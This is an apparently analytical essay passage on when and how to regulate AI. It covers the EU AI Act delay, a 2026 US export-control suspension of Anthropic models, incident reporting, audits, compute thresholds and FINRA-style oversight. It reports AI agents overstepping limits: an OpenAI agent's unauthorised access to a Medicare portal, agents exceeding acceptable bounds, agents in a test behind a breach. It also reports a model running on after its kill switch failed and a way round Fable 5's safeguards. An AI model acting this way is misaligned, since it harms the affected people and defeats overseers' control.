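The EU's experience shows that a government can pass a law early and still delay applying it. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. The first of these duties will now start in December 2027, more than three years after the Act entered into force.

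Entrenched technology does not obviously explain the postponement, because no regulator had yet tried to change a hiring system under the Act and found the cost too high. Still, the postponement gives employers another 16 months to buy such systems before they have to comply. If the argument against deferral is right, compliance will cost European employers more in 2027 than it would have in 2026, mainly because they will have more systems to check and replace. Regulators could test this by recording compliance costs for systems that employers bought before and after the original deadline.

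Although the amendment weakened parts of the Act, it also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026, according to the National Law Review. The Act already has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the companies behind these models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". LawAI warns that the scope of this duty is legally uncertain because it depends heavily on one definition. European officials still have a reporting duty in law that they can interpret and an office to enforce it, while American federal officials rely on voluntary reports or have to adapt a law written for something else.

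### The June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models

In June 2026 American officials did adapt such a law very quickly. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter barring any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from using its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

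The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards, and replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. On 26 June the department let a group of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases and report any malicious activity, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

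This gives some support to the case for waiting, because the government needed no new statute to withdraw a product that, by Anthropic's account, was available to hundreds of millions of people. The disruption was also limited, because customers could fall back on Anthropic's older models. Recalling a hospital's only scanner would be much more disruptive.

But the government could do this only because Anthropic ran the models on its own servers and chose to obey. The government also relied on legal authority that no court had tested. Export law normally covers goods and technology that leave the country. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it novel to treat access to a model as an export, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog expresses doubt that the law supports this. The essay also notes an exception for software that is already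 widely disseminated. If that exception covers published weights, the government could not use the same power against an open model, legally or in practice.

Critics with different political positions objected to how the government acted. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who usually oppose AI regulation, wrote that more such orders "will make companies slow-walk new models", according to R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation*. The Cato Institute (2026) complained that the order was opaque and took everyone by surprise, although it acknowledged that some scholars had said officials might one day use export controls this way. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process that a statute sets out in advance. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request. Its head, Sam Altman,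 said he accepted safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

The law professors Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, whom Ramzanali and Lenhart cite, call this kind of action "presidential regulation" and consider it less stable than a statute. In the suspension, for example, officials imposed the controls with one letter, narrowed them with another and lifted them after private negotiations, all in 18 days. Companies can learn little from this sequence about what would make their next model acceptable, and foreign governments can learn even less. Chatham House notes that Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos after weeks of talks, and that the EU lost it days later.

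The government's motive is also in some doubt. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a court had blocked the Pentagon's sanctions while the case continued. EFF, a digital rights group, argues that the label was retaliation for the company's refusal to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and that the export order was part of the same campaign. If EFF is right, the suspension is better evidence of the government's willingness to punish a company it dislikes than of its ability to manage risk. The Commerce Department's agreement to restore access so soon is some evidence against this view, but the deal required the company to cooperate on all its future models, and a government might apply such pressure to get that kind of concession.

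Even if officials meant well, they were acting on poor information. The government had joined weeks of safety tests before the launch, but it and the company disagreed about whether the flaw was serious, and after three years of waiting they still had no agreed standard to settle the question. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes that a public standards body lead such evaluations instead of the intelligence agencies. Chatham House adds that blocking a model just before or after release does not slow the research behind it.

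### How much delay explains

Some difficulties have risen since 2023 and others have fallen, but delay is responsible for only part of this.

| Difficulty | Change since 2023 | Most likely cause | Role of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing a hosted model | Little change | Companies still control their servers | None visible |
| Controlling open-weight models | Risen | Better models, more published copies | Moderate |
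| Understanding what models do | Risen | Growth in capability, new training methods | Small |
| Paying for strict limits | Risen | Investment and adoption | Large |
| Finding political support | Fallen, mostly in 2026 | Incidents, public alarm, elections | Indirect |
| Passing a federal statute | Little change | Divided government, Senate rules | Small |
| Overriding state laws | Risen | More state laws to override | Large |

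In Colorado and California, what AI laws covered may have mattered more than when they passed. Colorado passed a broad law in 2024 but replaced it with a weaker one two years later. California's governor vetoed a bill in 2024, but the state passed a narrower one the next year and still has it. Colorado's original Act applied to many ordinary businesses that use AI, while California's law covers only the largest developers and so has fewer opponents.

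Party politics explains several changes that people might otherwise blame on delay. The Biden administration briefly placed model weights under export control. Trump rescinded the rule after returning to office, as Lawfare recounts, and in June 2026 his administration improvised a control on access to Anthropic's models. The United States had acted early and lost the rule because of an election. Similarly, the White House opposed the Utah safety bill in February 2026 because it disliked state regulation, which it would presumably have disliked just as much in 2023.

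The effect of the incidents is harder to isolate, but they probably increased support that already existed. Obernolte and Trahan released their first draft in June, before the Hugging Face breach, so members of both parties were already interested in federal rules. But Lieu's bill came two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and NDTV Profit links the year's growth in public concern to both the cyberattacks and data centres.

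The incidents also complicate the claim that waiting makes regulation politically harder, because more capable models caused them and they gave regulators allies they did not have in 2023. AI resembles car safety before 1966 more than leaded petrol, because the harm was visible and the companies did not control all the evidence. But a government cannot count on such a warning. The breaches of 2026 were embarrassing and costly, but the companies and their victims recovered. If the first clear incident had involved an epidemic, political support for regulation would have come too late for the people it killed.

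The next Congress will be a better test of the political claim. Voters are worried, many companies say they want rules, and Saxena quotes Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, as saying that both large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure and outside audits. If Congress cannot pass even those measures in 2027 because the industry has grown too strong, that will be important support for the argument against deferral. If Congress passes them and Trump vetoes them, they will have failed more because of who is president than because of how long the country waited.

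## Policies that act early without fixing the rules for good

A government can require disclosure and outside audits early and still change its mind later. If Congress passes an AI law in 2027, the law may well begin with these measures. A government can also adopt rules that expire, limits that apply only once a model shows a dangerous ability, or regulators that can rewrite their own standards, and still change its mind. All of these measures depend on somebody acting when new information arrives, and they often fail at that step.

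### Information duties

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a portal for Australian Medicare statistics. The public learned of it when the prime minister disclosed it on 23 September, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). In a separate incident that month, an automated kill switch failed and a model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it by hand. Legislators considering a law that requires kill switches would want to know about such a failure, so a duty to report incidents can improve later rules as well as speed them up.

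The agency that receives the reports needs enough staff to read them. Fladgate cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents went beyond acceptable bounds. If an agency received 20,000 reports and spent two hours on each, it would need more than 20 full-time employees just to read them. It could ask for full reports only on serious incidents, but companies would then decide which ones were serious.

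Published safety protocols give outsiders a standard to hold a company to. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own published framework. But the developer can rewrite the framework, and even drop commitments from it, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Audits let outsiders check what companies say about themselves. The organisations that evaluate advanced models are mostly small nonprofits, such as METR and Apollo Research. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that nobody has settled who should pay them, how much access they should have or whom they should report to. An evaluator that depends on a developer for money and access has a reason to soften its criticism.

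Employees can tell evaluators where to look, but they may risk their jobs by doing so. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed the company had fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. A whistleblower law that protects only disclosures to the government might not cover an employee fired for that reason.

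These duties help a government act later only if the information reaches someone with the power to use it. The White House accord that six companies signed in September does little to meet this condition, because the auditors' reports go to each company's own board. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the companies promised internal monitoring, an internal team to check it, outside auditors and a board committee to review the auditors' reports. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

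Those dates are much earlier than any statute could have achieved. But AI Central's newsletter article *Incumbent Advantage* points out that every leading laboratory already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. The administration has also preferred this "self-policing" to broad legislation, so the accord looks more like a replacement for government action than a preparation for it.

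Audits can still help a government that decides to act. The FTC, which is investigating several AI companies, also plans to demand testimony from METR, according to AI Central. But developers may show evaluators less if they expect a regulator to question the evaluators afterwards. A law that guaranteed evaluators' access would reduce that problem, but a voluntary accord cannot.

### Sunset clauses, sandboxes and scheduled reviews

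A sunset clause makes a rule expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This keeps a bad rule from surviving through inaction, but it also lets a good rule lapse the same way. Renewal requires another vote, though the clause doesn't guarantee that evidence will decide it. Congress let a ten-year ban on some semi-automatic weapons lapse in 2004, while evidence about its effects was still inconclusive. Sixteen surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act were due to expire in 2005, but Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

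In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator lets selected companies test a product on real customers under supervision, often with some rules relaxed. Britain's financial regulator opened one in 2016, and the EU's AI Act requires member states to provide them for AI. A sandbox suits an AI tool that sorts insurance claims, because the regulator could find many of its errors within a few thousand claims and limit the damage. Sandboxes are less useful for harms that appear only when many systems interact. A regulator that has helped to develop a product may also find it awkward to reject.

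Planned adaptive regulation goes further than either. IRGC (2018), a report from a research centre on risk governance, describes it as a rule that includes a plan for its own review and revision. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, a survey by McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), adds the requirement that the government work to produce new evidence for the review.

They assembled 32 American initiatives for revising existing rules, and only five met both requirements. They excluded more than half because they could not confirm that the initiative had happened or because it had changed nothing substantial. Six were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and they could not confirm that any of these promises had been kept. The federal highway safety agency studied the effects of its rules, but its staff knew of no case where it had used a study to revise a rule.

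The researchers collected these cases informally, so five in 32 is not a reliable success rate. But studies of other agencies are no more encouraging. According to *Study cites gap between theory and practice in natural resource management* (2015), the law professor Robert Fischman and his co-author found that agencies managing land and wildlife promise to adjust their plans as they learn, but often do so in ways that fail to promote learning. Fischman and his co-author call this "AM Lite", where AM stands for adaptive management. Blais and Wagner (2008), in *Emerging Science, Adaptive Regulation, and the Problem of Rulemaking Ruts*, also conclude that new information has had little effect on American environmental rules.

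The best example McCray and colleagues found is air pollution regulation. In 1977 Congress required the EPA to review its health standards for major pollutants every five years. Agency scientists summarise the research, and outside experts check the summary before officials decide whether to change the standard. For fine particles, Congress also paid for a ten-year research programme timed to inform the reviews.

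The EPA first regulated all airborne particles together, then those under 10 micrometres, and later those under 2.5, as studies showed that smaller particles did more harm. McCray and colleagues cite estimates that the particle rules account for about two-thirds of the measured benefits of all American federal regulation.

The EPA still missed its deadlines and began several reviews only after opponents sued, which is an argument for making reviews a legal duty that outsiders can enforce. An AI law could copy that duty, along with the research budget and the separation of scientific from political judgment. The five-year cycle would be too slow for AI, because every model examined in the first review would probably be out of use by the second.

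### Computing thresholds that go out of date

The computing thresholds in AI laws, usually 10^25 or 10^26 operations, are convenient because officials can calculate a model's total before training begins. But that total measures the size of the training run rather than what the model can do.

A fixed threshold catches more small developers as computing gets cheaper, and it can also miss dangerous models as training methods improve. If developers need only a third as much computing each year as the year before to produce the same ability, a model that takes 3 × 10^26 operations to train this year would take about 3 × 10^25 in two years. It would then fall well below a threshold of 10^26 but be just as good at breaking into a hospital's network.

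*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes an initial threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute, which only a handful of models on the market exceed. A government agency would update the figure and eventually replace it with a test of capability. Thomas would not let the industry set the threshold, because established companies would gain from setting it in their own favor. The EU's AI Act already lets officials amend its threshold. In California, a state department recommends changes each year, but the legislature has to enact them. This gives developers more certainty in California than in the EU, but makes regulators there more likely to be stuck with a useless threshold.

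### Limits triggered by measured capabilities

A capability-triggered commitment specifies in advance what will happen if a model turns out to have a particular ability. For example, a company might test whether each new model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and promise that if one can, it will stop training more capable models until it has strong enough safeguards. This avoids restricting models for dangers they do not pose, and leaves room to tighten or relax restrictions as evidence arrives. But it works only if the test is good, somebody knows which safeguards are strong enough, and the company keeps its promise.

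Even a good test for dangerous models makes mistakes. Suppose one model in 50 is dangerous, and a test catches 80% of the dangerous models but wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, it would catch 16 dangerous ones, miss four and flag 49 safe ones. About three-quarters of the flagged models would be safe, so the first response to a flag should usually be closer examination, not a permanent ban. The four missed models are a reason to keep monitoring models after release.

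Anthropic made the best-known commitment of this kind in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy tied required safeguards to levels of capability, and the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. Anthropic removed that promise on 24 February 2026. The new version relies on a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

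Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes Anthropic's argument that if it paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think the company broke its commitments and that some now consider such pledges worthless.

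Anthropic's argument is reasonable, but most of it was true in 2023, when the company already had competitors and no federal regulator. Its hope that the industry would agree on the risks had changed. The episode is strong evidence that a company that can rewrite its own limit may do so when the limit becomes a burden. It is much weaker evidence against a legal limit, because a law would also bind Anthropic's American competitors, though not its Chinese ones.

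Anthropic could still pause after removing the pledge, and it suspended some training in August. But it was responding to security incidents, and the public had no standard set in advance for judging whether the pause was long enough.

Voluntary frameworks have also been useful as drafts for legislation. GovAI credits them as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. California's legislators adopted the practice of publishing a framework but left out the duty to pause. Publishing was easier to put into law because it placed little burden on companies.

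### Expert agencies and regulatory markets

An expert agency, such as the one Ramzanali and Lenhart propose, can update technical standards without waiting for the legislature. That flexibility also makes it easy for a new government to weaken the rules. Thomas argues that this has become more likely in the United States because the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will. He also doubts that Congress would let a civil servant earn roughly $1 million a year, his benchmark for a good AI engineer's pay.

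Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed regulatory markets in 2019. The government would decide what results it wants, license private regulators, and require every AI company to hire one. Competition is supposed to lead the regulators to find better ways of detecting danger, but they might compete to be lenient instead, since the companies choose them.

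In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) model how a government should pay these regulators. A "bounty" pays only when a regulator catches unsafe behaviour. A "vigilant" incentive pays unless the government finds that the regulator missed something it should have caught. In the model, AI companies see how careful the regulator is before deciding how safe to be. Suppose that careful regulation costs $1 million more than careless regulation, that the government pays $3 million, and that companies behave safely only under a careful regulator.

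| Regulator's choice | Companies' response | Profit under a bounty | Profit under a vigilant incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Safe | −$1 million | $2 million |
| Careless | Unsafe | 0 | 0 if the government notices, $3 million if not |

The bounty fails because it pays regulators only for catching misbehaviour, and a careful regulator deters companies from misbehaving. The vigilant incentive rewards deterrence, but with these numbers careful regulators earn more than careless ones only if the government notices more than a third of the failures that careless regulators miss.

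Bova and colleagues find that, when the risks are uncertain, regulatory markets balance safety against overregulation better than direct government regulation does. They stress that the government needs to monitor AI closely itself. A country that adopted regulatory markets because its officials knew little about AI would therefore struggle to run them.

### A self-regulator modelled on FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers. Brokers fund it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind and now its chair, proposed a similar body for AI in July 2026.

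In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis suggests that developers of the most capable models at first submit them voluntarily for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Scores on a set of tests would decide which models counted as frontier models, and the rest would be exempt. The reviewing body might update its evaluations every quarter and would eventually write tests that developers could not see in advance.

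A company could avoid regulation under this plan by making its model score badly. Hassabis expects the label "Frontier Lab" to carry prestige, which would give companies a reason to score well. That reason might be enough while the review is voluntary, but it is less likely to be enough once a high score could delay a release.

The plan's value depends on who controls the body. Thomas says the main features of this kind of regulator are mandatory membership, industry funding and a government supervisor with a veto. He would give independent members a majority of two or three on the board, as FINRA does, and fund the body through a charge on companies that sell computing power, so that it does not depend on any one developer. He also predicts that, without pressure, the industry would write one acceptable set of rules and then stop. The supervisor should therefore be able to demand a new rule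 by a deadline and write the rule itself if the industry's version is inadequate.

The version that companies are now building lacks that pressure. Hassabis told Axios that he hoped to see a supervised body running by the end of 2026 (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). The White House drafted an order but stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia objected to new rules, according to 李 (2026) in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then planned a Standards Authority for Frontier AI that would open by early 2027 without government oversight, The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).

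This authority would support testing before release, set norms for reporting incidents and accredit auditors, 李 reports. Doing this work now could save a later regulator years. But without a statute the authority cannot make anyone join, and Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to join the first round of evaluations. Some people in the industry fear that the authority would exclude competitors. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has the same worry about letting laboratories coordinate on safety. He said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for exemptions from competition law while lobbying for new regulations, and called this "moat digging", according to Fladgate.

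### Building resilience instead of restricting development

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly. They oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because such policies get harder to enforce as training becomes cheaper and leave society dependent on a few companies whose failures would affect everyone.

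Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means improving society's ability to absorb harm wherever it comes from. A model asked to write a polite email about an unpaid invoice cannot distinguish an accountant from a fraudster. An email filter can detect that the same message went to 10,000 strangers, so they would rather strengthen the filter than restrict the model. They also want governments to hire technical experts, fund research on risks, and support incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which many people who favour stricter rules also want.

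Resilience is especially attractive because nobody has to predict which model will be dangerous. It also works against foreign and open-weight models, which are hard to control with American rules. Software companies can repair a weakness whether an American model, a Chinese model or a person found it.

This approach works less well when defence is slower than attack. Scientists developed COVID-19 vaccines remarkably quickly, but they still needed almost a year. Defence also has the externality problem that regulation is supposed to solve, because a small hospital pays for better security while the AI company whose model made that security necessary pays nothing. Slow adoption by ordinary businesses does not prevent every serious incident either, since the July breach of Hugging Face came from agents in a test of an unreleased model.

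Restriction and resilience can support each other. If a developer waits three months before publicly releasing a model that is good at hacking, hospitals can use the time to secure their systems, but the delay achieves little if they don't. Resilience can also limit entrenchment. A hospital that regularly practises working without its AI system can more easily switch it off when a regulator finds a fault.

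### Whether light rules grow into heavy ones

Opponents of early rules fear that reporting duties are a first step towards licensing. The proposals provide some evidence for this. Hassabis's review would start as voluntary and become compulsory, and he writes that it "could be ratcheted up" as far as coordinating a slowdown. The White House accord says that its measures may later make sense as laws. AI Central thinks such laws would suit the companies that signed the accord, because they already comply and smaller competitors would have to catch up.

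But governments also loosen and delay rules. Colorado replaced its broad AI law with a weaker one, and the EU postponed its main duties for high-risk systems. McCray and colleagues found that the EPA's scheduled reviews tightened some air quality standards and relaxed others. A rule that becomes stricter because evidence of harm has accumulated is also working as intended, and anyone who wants governments to wait for evidence should welcome the change.

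The fear is more justified when an agency can turn a reporting duty into a licensing requirement on its own authority. Legislators could prevent this by requiring a separate vote to grant any power to block releases. The government would then respond more slowly in an emergency, so there is good reason to allow a short suspension that expires unless a court or the legislature extends it.

### False assurance while adoption continues

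Supporters of strict rules worry instead that mild measures make people feel safe while businesses become dependent on AI. Burnat and Davidson's proxy compliance is one form of this, and new institutions can have the same effect. 李 quotes someone who worked with an earlier industry forum, who said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating another organisation. On 4 December 2026, King Charles launched AI principles at Buckingham Palace with executives from several leading companies. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), the principles are not meant to shape regulation.

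This objection is strong because information duties do almost nothing to slow adoption. In the earlier hospital example, the cost of removing the system would rise from 4 to 19 during five years of collecting reports. The government would know far more by then, but it might no longer be willing to remove the system. The American privacy debate followed this pattern after the FTC's survey of websites in 2000.

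Stricter rules can give false assurance too, since a licence may rest on a test that misses the danger. The remedy for both is to decide in advance what the government will do with the information. For example, a reporting law could require hospitals to get approval before installing new systems that might have a certain kind of fault if auditors still cannot detect that fault after three years. Legislators could still postpone the requirement, as the EU did with its own, but they would have to vote publicly to do so, whereas under an ordinary reporting law they can avoid acting by ignoring the reports.
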